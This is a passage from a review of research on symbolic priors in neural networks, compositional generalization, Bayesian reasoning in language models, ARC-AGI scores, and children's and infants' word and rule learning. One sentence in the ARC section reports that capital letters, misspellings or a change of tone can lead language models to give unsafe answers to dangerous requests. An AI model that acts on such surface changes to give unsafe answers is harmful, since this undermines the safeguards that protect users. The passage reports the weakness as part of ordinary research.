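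Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, did the same with Rational Rules, the grammar of feature lists that Goodman and colleagues had tested on human concept learning. They first trained their network on 10,000 concepts sampled from the grammar, with some labels deliberately wrong, then gave it Medin and Schaffer's nine training objects. Its answers accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 98 per cent for Rational Rules itself. The same network without the earlier training accounted for none of it, but this is a weak baseline because that network gave all 16 objects the same probability, 0.52, and so had learned nothing from the examples.

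Both studies began with a symbolic prior that already suited the test. They show that a network can store such a prior in its weights and use it without a built-in grammar, but not how people acquire their priors. McCoy and Griffiths say they use meta-learning only to give a network a chosen bias.

### Combining rules

Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to neural networks concerned composition more than speed. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to meet it with an invented language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. Four words name colours, so "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. The other three words are functions:

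- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
- "Blicket" alternates its neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

A learner who understands all this can work out "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The part before "kiki" gives green red green, and the part after it gives blue. "Kiki" swaps the two parts, so the answer is blue green red green.

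Twenty-five people saw 14 examples and translated 10 new sentences. The network was a small transformer, the type behind today's language models. It trained on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own random word meanings and function rules, and the examples were part of its input. Its weights then stayed fixed while it was tested on the language people had learned. The table shows the best of ten training runs.

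| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences translated according to the rules | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| The same, for outputs longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one colour per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from sampling the network's answers in proportion to their probability. When the network always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes.

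The network's errors resemble people's partly because of how it was trained. Lake and Baroni replaced some of the correct answers in the practice tasks with typical human mistakes, at about the rate people make them. A symbolic model built to make the same kinds of mistakes predicted people's answers equally well. In a second experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of sentences without any examples. After training on some of these people's guesses, the network predicted the others' guesses far more accurately than the symbolic model did.

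Lake and Baroni also used SCAN, a standard test in which a network translates commands into actions. In one part, the training data contain a single example of "jump", and the network must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer got 99 per cent of these wrong, while one trained with meta-learning got 0.22 per cent wrong. But the meta-learning network failed every time the correct output was longer than any in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning helps a standard network answer new questions when the task resembles the practice tasks, but not when the task is of a different kind.

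Later critics pressed this point. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that a system with human-like composition should avoid unsystematic errors, and that Lake and Baroni's network makes several kinds of them. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained the network and scored 95.2 per cent on its standard test, then examined the test. Of its 200 grammars, 178 used a combination of rule forms that had also occurred in training, and only one contained a rule form that had not.

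They then varied the sentences systematically. Accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent on two-word sentences to 64.5 per cent on eight-word ones, and to 16.3 per cent on nine-word ones, which were one word longer than any in practice. The network scored zero on functions that output one of their arguments, a form absent from practice. It could answer both halves of a two-rule chain correctly and still fail on the whole chain. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it recombines familiar patterns and has not abstracted the rules.

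That conclusion seems right for this network, since someone who knows the rule for "kiki" still knows it when a sentence reaches nine words. It applies less clearly to meta-learning in general. The network had only about 1.4 million weights and was trained on a narrow range of short sentences, and *Compositional-ARC* (2025) has since extended the method to spatial puzzles. People also make more mistakes as sentences get longer, so a fair comparison would give people and the network the same long sentences and compare the kinds of mistakes they make.

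### From behaviour to symbols in the mind

Psychologists have long cited three human abilities as signs that the mind works with symbols: people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences that nobody has said before, and learn from a few examples. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this evidence is now much weaker, because networks without built-in symbols show the same abilities. About 67 per cent of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training text. If two very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, the behaviour alone does not tell us which mechanism people have.

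The argument does not show that minds lack symbols, but Griffiths and colleagues say the claim that symbols are part of the mind's machinery now needs other evidence, such as patterns of error and reaction times on tasks unlike anything in a model's training data.

They still give symbolic systems an important role at Marr's level of computational theory, which concerns what problem a system solves. The languages in McCoy and Griffiths's experiment were sets of strings defined by rules, and nobody could explain the network's success without mentioning those rules. On this view, a grammar or logic describes the problem that people or networks have to solve, and a network describes how they approximately solve it.

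An obvious objection is that the networks got their abilities from symbols. A grammar generated the strings in one experiment and the coloured circles in the other, and language models train on human writing, mathematics and computer code. Griffiths and colleagues accept this and regard it as a reason to keep symbols at the computational level. The objection does not refute their point about machinery, because a network could run without symbols even if its training data came from them. It is a stronger objection to any claim that such networks explain how symbolic abilities arise.

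Children also grow up with a symbolic system, because adults talk to them. But they learn language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. Networks trained on as few words as a child hears are much less capable. Lake and Baroni admit that no child practises on 100,000 artificial grammars, but they think children may get better at combining words through practice and incentives, much as they get better at learning words with age.

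A trained network may also contain something like symbols. Researchers have found components in transformers called induction heads, which copy an item from earlier in the text largely regardless of what the item is. This is close to what a variable does when a learner of ABB hears "wo fe" and expects another "fe". Other components work together to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", although small changes in the sentence's structure can break the mechanism. If networks like these do implement symbols, they are not an alternative to a language of thought. Griffiths and colleagues expect networks to fall somewhere between fully implementing symbols and having none.

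### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

Ordinary language models may be meta-learners too. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that human-like composition appears both in networks trained for it and in large language models. It also cites the suggestion that predicting the next word over enough text amounts to training on many small tasks. If so, these models should revise their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

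Testing this is difficult because a model's answers do not directly reveal its prior. One method, borrowed from psychology, uses a chain of guesses. The researcher tells the model how many of 10 coin tosses were heads and asks how many to expect in 100. A computer then simulates 10 tosses of a coin with the predicted bias, and the researcher repeats the question with the new result. If the model draws each answer at random from its posterior, its guesses eventually follow its prior. In earlier work, language models seemed to expect coins that always land the same way up.

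Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a prior. A model that simply scales 3 heads in 10 up to 30 in 100 will also end up at one extreme, because once the simulated tosses happen to give 0 heads, every later answer is 0. To test whether a model had a prior, they started the chain from different numbers of heads. The results for GPT-4o mini depended on the starting point, so they did not reflect a prior. Those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not depend on it, and centred on fair coins. When asked how long a person of a given age would live, all six models behaved as if they had a stable prior.

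Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, compared models and people with an ideal Bayesian player. The player faces four buttons. One shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the others half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, with some buttons blocked on each turn, the player names the biased button. If the first press shows red, the probability that this button is biased rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent. If a second press of the same button shows green, the probability falls to about 11 per cent.

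The ideal player wins 67.8 per cent of games, while people and the best models won about 61 per cent. Models did much better when they wrote out long chains of reasoning first, mainly because they drew better conclusions from the presses they had made. This reduced the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but those from poor choices of button by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press. Children also choose much of what they look at and touch, so skill at choosing matters for any comparison with human learning.

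Training can bring a model closer to Bayes' rule. Qiu and colleagues had trained models to recommend flights to a user whose preferences they had to infer from earlier choices. One version learned from the user's true choices, and another from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong because the assistant was still uncertain. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, found that the version trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant on 84 per cent of new problems, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on true choices. The recommendations probably worked better because they depended only on evidence that the model also had.

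Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both versions, more accurately in the one with Bayesian training. Transplanting that version's internal states into the other improved the other's recommendations, but not to the same level. Bayesian training therefore seems to have changed both what the model represents about the user and how it uses that information.

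Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) produced training material of this kind in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had a language model invent nearly 15,000 situations in sport, healthcare and everyday life, and write a probabilistic program for each. Running the programs gave a full probability distribution for each question, and they trained small language models to reproduce these distributions. On sports problems like those of Wong and colleagues, the model's estimates accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in people's judgements before training and 77.5 per cent afterwards. Wong and colleagues' system, which writes and runs a program for each problem, reached 76.9 per cent.

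The small model answered without an explicit calculation because it had already trained on the results of thousands of such calculations. Some of the skill carried over to new subjects. A version trained only on sport also made smaller errors on healthcare questions. But if the language model writes a program that misrepresents the situation, the small model will learn the mistake.

### Finding rules in puzzles and games

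In the ARC-AGI tests, the solver has to find a rule from very little experience. ARC-AGI-2 is a newer set of ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, the player sees only a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the player's number of actions with the number people needed on their first attempt, and 100 per cent means matching people on every level.

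In *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3 per cent for OpenAI's o3. By 17 November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 per cent, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8. Progress was even faster on the games of ARC-AGI-3, where the best score was 0.51 per cent at the benchmark's release in March 2026.

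The game scores depend heavily on the setup, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. In the standard setup, every model has the same simple interface and keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own tools, which also keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. OpenAI argued for this approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026).

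| OpenAI model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the same setup, at 79 per cent. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels.

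These models have no grammar of game rules built in, but they write symbols as they play. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, saw this as vindication of his long campaign for symbolic models of the world, and added that nobody knows how robust the ability is. Zeng and colleagues instead required older models to write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything seen so far, and plan with it. With this method, Claude models reached 99 per cent on the public games without any change to their weights.

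*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that also writes and tests programs. It scored 87 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, using a freely available model on modest hardware.

The results therefore partly support both camps. A network can learn a new game as quickly as a person without symbols in its design, but explicit symbols help it do so. Written notes explain only part of this, since GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when it also kept its hidden reasoning, whose form outsiders cannot see. The scores also measure only how much a model learns from a new game, not the enormous training it had before it could learn so quickly.

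High scores can also hide uneven performance. Griffiths and colleagues noted in 2025 that capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone could lead language models to give unsafe answers to dangerous requests. A learner that had fully grasped a rule would still apply it when such details changed. People are not perfectly consistent either, and like language models, they judge the logic of an argument less well when their knowledge of the world interferes.

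## Whether children generalise from samples as Bayes' rule predicts

Most of the judgements that the models in earlier sections matched came from adults, who have decades of experience with words and categories. A theory of how children learn also needs evidence from children. The Bayesian account makes two predictions about word learning that can be tested directly. Children who see three Dalmatians called "fep" should give the word a narrower meaning than children who see only one, and the difference should be larger if the person who chose the three dogs knows what "fep" means.

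Both predictions follow from the size principle. If the category of dogs is four times as large as the category of Dalmatians, three Dalmatians that a knowledgeable speaker picks as examples of "fep" multiply the odds that the word means "Dalmatian" rather than "dog" by 64. If the speaker picks only one Dalmatian, and the child picks two more and hears that they are also feps, the odds rise only by a factor of 4. The child's two picks don't change the odds because they would be feps under either meaning.

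### One example or three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether extra examples lead people to give a new word a narrower meaning. Participants saw one or three pictures labelled with a made-up word, such as "fep", that was presented as part of another language. They then picked out the other feps from 24 photographs. If the examples were Dalmatians, the photographs included two more Dalmatians, two dogs of other breeds, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles. The key measure is how often people chose the dogs of other breeds, or the equivalent items when the examples were vegetables or vehicles.

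*Learning Words* (Spencer, Perone and colleagues, 2011) reproduces figures showing that adults chose them 76 per cent of the time after one example and 9 per cent after three. For children, whose ages papers give as either three to four or three and a half to five, the figures were 40 and 6 per cent. Children therefore also narrowed the word's meaning, although they started out more cautious than adults.

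Spencer and colleagues proposed an explanation that uses no probabilities. When people see three nearly identical objects side by side, they compare them, then notice and remember the fine details they share. Someone looking at three green peppers might see that each has a dark patch near the stem, and then reject a yellow pepper that lacks one. This is close to Gentner's idea that comparison brings out what examples have in common. If Spencer and colleagues' explanation is right, the narrowing should depend on seeing the examples together, but children don't usually encounter the things that words name in this way.

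Spencer and colleagues therefore showed adults the three pictures one at a time, for a second each, and went through them twice. The table compares their results with Xu and Tenenbaum's. The percentages show how often people extended the word to the other breeds or their equivalents.

| Participants | How the examples appeared | Which trials came first | After one example | After three similar examples |
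|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum's adults | together | one example | 76% | 9% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum's children | together | separate groups | 40% | 6% |
| Spencer and colleagues, 19 adults | together | either | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, 20 adults | one at a time | three examples | 31% | 53% |
| Spencer and colleagues, 19 adults | one at a time | six examples | 40% | 52% (after six) |
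| Spencer and colleagues, extra experiment | together | three examples | 25% | 17% |
| The same, with an added study phase | together | three examples | 16% | 11% |

When the examples appeared one at a time, the effect reversed, and people gave the word a broader meaning after three examples than after one. They did not narrow the meaning after six examples either, although with categories of the sizes above, six examples should have multiplied the odds of "Dalmatian" by 4,096. Spencer and colleagues concluded that timing limits what people learn more than the size principle does.

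The reversal is also a problem for the comparison account, which can explain why examples shown in sequence narrow a word's meaning less, but not why three of them should broaden it. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves make this point in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, and add that people should be able to remember and compare three pictures seen within a few seconds.

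### Trial order

The table also shows that the experiments differed in trial order, which has nothing to do with comparison. Both experiments that presented examples one at a time put the trials with several examples before the trials with one. To check whether this order mattered, Spencer and colleagues ran extra experiments that showed the examples simultaneously, with the three-example trials first. They concluded that order did not matter, yet in those experiments the gap between one example and three shrank from 38 percentage points to 8 and 4.

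Lewis and Frank (2018) investigated this in *Still Suspicious*, with 12 experiments on 600 adults recruited online. They varied the timing, the order and grouping of the trials, and whether the same made-up word named the single example and the three examples. The table gives the effect size *d* for each experiment. A positive *d* means that people gave the word a narrower meaning after three examples than after one, as Xu and Tenenbaum found, and a negative *d* means that they gave it a broader one.

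| | One-example trials first | Three-example trials first |
|---|---|---|
| Examples together | 1.27, 1.20, 1.10 | 0.02, −0.02, −0.04 |
| Examples one at a time | 1.43, 1.24, 1.27 | −0.43, −0.30, −0.18 |

Both findings held up in replications, with exact repeats of Xu and Tenenbaum's method giving the 1.27 and 1.20 at the top left and a repeat of the reversal giving the −0.43. But the effect appeared in all six experiments that began with one example, however the examples were timed, and in none of the six that began with three. When Lewis and Frank combined their results with the earlier ones, order was the only one of the four factors that reliably predicted the size of the effect. A further analysis found that order and timing also interacted, because the results turned negative only when three examples came first and appeared one at a time.

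Order mattered mainly because it changed people's answers about the single example. Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has already seen three green peppers treats a lone green pepper as the fourth in the series, and so keeps the narrow meaning. A Bayesian learner who pooled the trials would do the same. This explanation is weakened by the fact that order had the same effect when the single pepper had a new name, which should have told people they were learning a different word. Lewis and Frank reply that people may have paid little attention to the names, since nobody tested them on the names later.

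In an unpublished study, Goldberg and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each of 411 adults only one trial. People interpreted the word more narrowly after three examples, whether the examples appeared together or in sequence, and the two presentations did not differ significantly. Another 100 adults saw the same picture three times in a row, and they narrowed the word's meaning about as much as people who saw three different dogs. This is a slight problem for the Bayesian account, because three views of one dog provide no more evidence than one, although people may have taken the pictures for three similar dogs.

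Timing may still have some effect of its own. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data using only the trials each person did first, to remove the effect of order. Both the number of examples and their timing mattered, but number mattered much more. People gave words broader meanings when the pictures appeared one at a time, which Xu and Tenenbaum's model does not predict. However, Caplan found no sign that timing mattered more for three examples than for one. It should matter more for three if it works by letting people compare examples.

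### Models without Bayes' rule

Two computer models show how comparison could narrow a word's meaning without the learner weighing hypotheses. Caplan's represents the meaning as a list of features, each with a strength between 0 and 1. In an example adapted from one of Caplan's, with a stricter cut-off, a learner sees one Dalmatian called a "fep" and stores its spots at 0.3, its general dog features at 0.8 and its animal features at 0.3. She then accepts any new object as a fep unless the strengths of the features it lacks add up to more than 0.5. She accepts a poodle because it lacks only the spots, at 0.3. She rejects a bee because it lacks the spots and the dog features, which add up to 1.1.

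If a child sees three Dalmatians together, their features add up. The value for spots rises to 0.9, and she no longer accepts the poodle as a fep. If she sees them one at a time, she forms her idea of the word from the first one. The other two fit that idea, so she leaves it unchanged and still accepts the poodle.

The model therefore generalises from three Dalmatians shown in sequence much as it does from one. This roughly matches the experiments by Spencer and colleagues, which Caplan used to test the model, but not those by Lewis and Frank. Lewis and Frank's participants narrowed the word's meaning just as strongly when the examples came in sequence as when they appeared together, as long as the one-example trials came first.

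Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, simulated layers of interacting neurons. In their model, when similar objects appear together, the neural activity for each inhibits the activity for the others, which sharpens the pattern each object leaves and narrows the word's meaning. The model fitted each of the three main experiments by Spencer and colleagues better than Xu and Tenenbaum's Bayesian model did, even after a penalty for having 19 adjustable settings rather than 2. On the experiment with six examples, the Bayesian model did worse than a rule that predicted 50 per cent for everything.

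Jenkins and colleagues also allowed the Bayesian model to assume weak sampling, in case people had taken the pictures in a sequence for repeated views of one object. This did not improve the fit, and it could not have produced a reversal, since weak sampling can only remove the narrowing. However, the reversal appeared only when the three-example trials came first, so a model that explains it by timing alone may be wrong.

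Bayes' rule predicts the narrowing from one example to three, but so does any theory in which people compare what they see with what they remember. The narrowing therefore does not settle which account is right. The effect of timing counts against a model in which only the number of examples matters, but it could also reflect the memory limits of a learner who otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

### Evidence from children

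The experiments that produced the reversal, and those that traced it to the order of trials, tested only adults, so they do not directly show whether seeing three examples leads a four-year-old to interpret a word more narrowly. Xu and Tenenbaum's result for children avoids the order problem because different children saw one example and three examples. Lewis and Frank estimate its effect size at 1.01, using the spread of answers in another laboratory's experiment.

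Later studies of children are less favourable to the Bayesian account. The account implies that children who know more about categories should narrow a word's meaning more after several similar examples. In 2015, Jenkins, Samuelson, Smith and Spencer tested this with three- to five-year-olds and found that the children who knew more generalised more broadly than both the children who knew less and adults. The Bayesian model could not reproduce this result even when the researchers built it from children's own judgements of similarity.

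*Being Suspicious of Suspicious Coincidences* (Wang and Trueswell, 2019) tested children in conditions closer to everyday word learning. Thirty-two children aged three to five heard sentences such as "I see a puziv!" in a series of separate scenes. Even when every puziv had been a Dalmatian, the children strongly preferred the meaning "dog". They settled on "Dalmatian" only when the words they were learning contrasted at that level, for example if one word named Dalmatians and another named a different breed. In a second experiment with 20 children, some chose the narrow meaning when the speaker added "It's a kind of dog."

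These children had the evidence that should have made "dog" improbable, and most did not use it. A strong enough prior for middle-sized categories would produce the same answers in a Bayesian model, but when Xu and Tenenbaum added such a preference to theirs, it improved the fit for adults and not for children. Wang and Trueswell suggest that children carry a tentative meaning from one scene to the next, rather than a record of the objects they saw. A child who has settled on "dog" and forgotten the details of each dog cannot notice a coincidence among the examples.

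Timing also seems to affect how children generalise outside word learning. Caplan describes experiments in which three-year-olds learned a hidden property of some animals and then judged whether other animals had it. They generalised more broadly when the animals appeared one by one than in groups. On present evidence, preschoolers can narrow a word's meaning after seeing three examples together, but nobody has shown that they do so reliably when the examples are spread out over time, as they usually are at home.

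### Who chose the examples

Experimenters can separate the two accounts by keeping the examples the same and changing only how they are chosen. A learner who simply compares three Dalmatians should draw the same conclusion whoever picked them, whereas a Bayesian learner should take into account how they were picked. Xu and Tenenbaum tested this with 14 adults and 24 children. In one condition, a knowledgeable teacher showed the learner three examples from the same narrow category. In the other, the teacher showed one, and the learner picked two more and found out that they were right. Both groups saw the same kind of evidence, but learners whose teacher picked all three examples chose the narrow meaning more often. The effect sizes were 1.49 for adults and 1.21 for children, but both estimates were very imprecise, and the interval for adults ran from 0.01 to 2.97.

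Spencer and colleagues concede that memory and perception do not straightforwardly explain this result. If the result is real, it is therefore stronger evidence for the Bayesian account than the difference between one example and three.

*Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016) reports five attempts to repeat Xu and Tenenbaum's 2007 sampling experiment, all with adults. Lewis and Frank recruited 1,185 people and analysed the answers of 803.

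| Experiment | Setting | People analysed | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | online, no picture of the teacher | 195 | 0.17 |
| 2 | online, with a picture of the teacher | 90 | 0.33 |
| 3 | in person | 31 | 0.45 |
| 4 | online, with narrow categories that varied less | 140 | 0.59 |
| 5 | same as 4 | 347 | 0.71 |

All five results went in the predicted direction, but only the last two were statistically significant. Combining them with the two original results gave an effect size of 0.53, about a third of the original figure for adults. The effect may be larger when the narrow categories are more uniform, as the size principle predicts. They were more uniform in the last two experiments and in Xu and Tenenbaum's. Lewis and Frank warn against reading much into the differences, because experiments 4 and 5 were identical but their effect sizes still differed by 0.12.

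The experimenters also had to drop people in the learner's condition who picked objects from outside the narrow category, since those people had seen different evidence. Those who remained had chosen cautiously, which would tend to reduce the difference between the conditions. On the other hand, people who search for examples themselves may pay more attention to the alternatives than people who watch a teacher, and this could broaden their answers without any reasoning about samples.

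Adults therefore seem to be moderately sensitive to who chose the examples. For word learning in children, the evidence is still Xu and Tenenbaum's 24 participants. In a related 2011 experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues, described by Lewis and Frank, children who saw a knowledgeable teacher demonstrate one of a toy's functions later discovered fewer of the others than children who saw the same thing happen by accident. The taught children seem to have assumed that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing.

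### Infants and the squeaky balls

Experimenters can also test sensitivity to sampling without using words, by studying infants. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, ran five experiments with 130 infants with an average age of 15 months. Each infant saw a box with a clear front that held blue and yellow balls. The experimenter took out one or more blue balls and squeezed each to make it squeak. She then gave the infant a yellow ball, which did not squeak, and the researchers counted how many infants squeezed it within 30 seconds.

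If a box holds mostly yellow balls and someone takes out three blue ones in a row, she is probably not picking at random. She may be picking the balls that squeak, which suggests that the yellow ones do not. If the box holds mostly blue balls, three blue ones in a row are unsurprising and give little evidence about whether the yellow ones squeak.

Gweon and colleagues put this into numbers. Suppose a quarter of the balls are blue. If every ball squeaks, the chance of drawing three blue ones is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 0.016, even for someone who deliberately picks squeaky balls. If only the blue balls squeak, someone who picks squeaky balls is certain to draw three blue ones, while someone who picks at random still has a chance of 0.016. If the infant considers both ways of picking equally probable, the average is about 0.51. Dividing 0.016 by 0.51 gives 0.03, which is the Bayes factor for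 "all balls squeak" against "only blue balls squeak". In general,

Bayes factor = βⁿ / (α + (1 − α)βⁿ)

where β is the proportion of blue balls, *n* is the number drawn, and α is the prior probability that the experimenter is picking squeaky balls on purpose. The lower the factor, the less reason an infant has to expect a squeak from the yellow ball.

| Box | Blue balls drawn | How they came out | Bayes factor | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
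|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly blue | 3 | by hand | 0.59 | 80% |
| mostly yellow | 3 | by hand | 0.03 | 33% |
| mostly yellow | 3 | by hand (repeat) | 0.03 | 38% |
| mostly yellow | 2 | by hand | 0.12 | 47% |
| mostly yellow | 1 | by hand | 0.40 | 82% |
| mostly yellow | 1, squeezed six times | by hand | 0.40 | 82% |
| mostly yellow | 3 | shaken out of the box | 1.00 | 76% |
| mostly blue | 3 | by hand, with obvious care | 0.42 | 73% |

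The comparison account does not easily explain the top two rows. Both groups saw the same three blue balls and the same squeezes, and only the balls left in the box differed. A learner who only compared or remembered the examples would have treated the yellow ball the same way both times. Longer exposure to blue balls does not explain the results either, since infants who saw one blue ball squeezed six times still squeezed the yellow one. When the experimenter shook three balls out of the box, which made the draw look random, infants squeezed the yellow ball, as the calculation predicts.

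The infants' average number of squeezes correlated at 0.97 with the model's predictions across the eight conditions. A version in which infants always expect deliberate picking correlated nearly as well, at 0.92, so the experiments do not show whether infants work out how the experimenter is picking or assume the picking is deliberate. The predictions of a version in which infants always expect random picking were unrelated to the number of squeezes.

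Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, object that the model's hypotheses are arbitrary. The model allows two ideas about which balls squeak and two about how the experimenter picked the blue ones. An infant might also wonder how she picked the yellow one, or whether only some balls of each colour squeak. Davis and Marcus count 43 distinct combinations of such ideas and more than 7,500 reasonable models that a theorist could build from them. They suggest, for example, that infants might think balls of the rarer colour are special and therefore squeakier.

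That idea would explain why infants squeezed the yellow ball less when yellow was common, but not why one blue ball from the same box had so little effect, or why shaking the box made a difference. The objection therefore weakens the claim that infants do this particular calculation more than it weakens the evidence that they notice how a sample was produced.

Related findings have held up reasonably well. Gweon and colleagues cite work in which 11-month-olds expected a random sample to resemble the box it came from, but not when the experimenter had shown a preference for certain objects. *Infants’ Looking to Surprising Events* (2016) reports that several studies, using looking times, crawling and searching, have replicated the finding that infants react to improbable samples. It also describes limits, such as 12-month-olds failing to make such inferences when a single object was drawn.

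*Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information* (2019) found no difference in 18-month-olds' pupil responses in a sampling task where non-human characters did the picking. One explanation the paper offers is that infants expect people, but not other agents, to choose deliberately. In earlier work, infants who saw a non-random sample expected that a person, not a mechanical claw, had drawn it.

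The squeaky-ball experiments had only 15 to 17 infants in each group, and no direct replication seems to have been published. A new version would also need one more condition, because the experimenter shook out the yellow ball when she had shaken out the blue ones, but handed it over in the comparison groups. To check whether the shaking itself made infants keener to squeeze, an experimenter could pick three blue balls by hand from the mostly yellow box and then shake out the yellow one.

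## Whether infants learn abstract rules

The infants in the squeaky-ball experiments showed what they expected by squeezing a ball, but with younger babies psychologists usually have to rely on how long they look or listen. In the best-known experiments of this kind, published by Marcus and colleagues in 1999, seven-month-olds heard two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as ABB and then seemed to recognise the pattern in new syllables. Textbooks on language acquisition often cite the finding, and modellers with competing theories have all fitted them to it. Two large studies have since tried to reproduce it, and neither found an effect.

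### How a looking-time study works

The 1999 experiments used the head-turn preference procedure. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023) copied it as closely as they could and describe it step by step in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*. An infant sits on a parent's lap in a quiet room. The parent wears headphones playing music and speech, so as not to hear the syllables and react to them. A light flashes in front of the infant while loudspeakers play 16 three-syllable sentences in one pattern, such as ABB. Each sentence plays three times, in random order, whether or not the infant pays attention.

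In the test, a light flashes on one side. When the infant turns towards it, a nearby loudspeaker repeats a sentence made of new syllables, such as "ba po po" (ABB) or "ba po ba" (ABA). The sentence plays for up to 15 seconds, or until the infant looks away for more than two. A hidden experimenter, who does not know which sentence is playing, records how long the infant looks. Each infant gets 12 trials, half in the familiar pattern and half in the other.

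The light carries no information about the sentence, so a longer look suggests more interest in the sound. Half the infants train on ABA and half on ABB, so a general preference for one pattern would cancel out. If infants still look longer, on average, when a sentence breaks their training pattern, they must have noticed something that distinguishes the two patterns.

Equal looking times are harder to interpret, since infants may have learned the pattern and found both kinds of sentence equally interesting. Infants who are still learning a pattern may also prefer to hear more of it rather than a new one, and some researchers have counted a preference for the familiar pattern as evidence of learning. Accepting a preference in either direction makes it easier to find an effect by chance.

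### The 1999 experiments

Marcus and colleagues tested 16 seven-month-olds in each of three experiments. The table gives their results as Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) report them in *ManyBabies 3*, the larger of the two replications.

| Experiment | Patterns compared | Infants who listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern | Effect size *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 15 of 16 | 1.13 |
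| 2 | ABA and ABB, with the sounds controlled | 15 of 16 | 0.76 |
| 3 | AAB and ABB | 16 of 16 | 1.19 |

In the first experiment, infants listened to the unfamiliar pattern about 40 per cent longer, and 15 of the 16 preferred it. If each infant had been equally likely to prefer either pattern, 15 or more would have preferred the unfamiliar one in only about one in 3,900 experiments.

The other two experiments tested simpler explanations. In the first experiment, the ABA sentences happened to follow a regular sequence of voiced and voiceless consonants, which infants could have learned instead of the pattern. The second experiment removed this clue. The third compared AAB with ABB, because infants could have told ABB from ABA just by noticing that only ABB has a doubled syllable. AAB and ABB both have one, so infants also had to notice where it came.

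### Rules, networks and the narrowest hypothesis

Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules with variables. They argued that the simple recurrent network, a common type of neural network, cannot learn such rules because it cannot represent variables.

Other researchers, including Altmann and Dienes, Seidenberg and Elman, and Sirois and colleagues, soon published networks that did reproduce the infants' behaviour. Alhama and Zuidema reviewed these models in 2019, and Visser and colleagues cite their review in concluding that the dispute remains unresolved.

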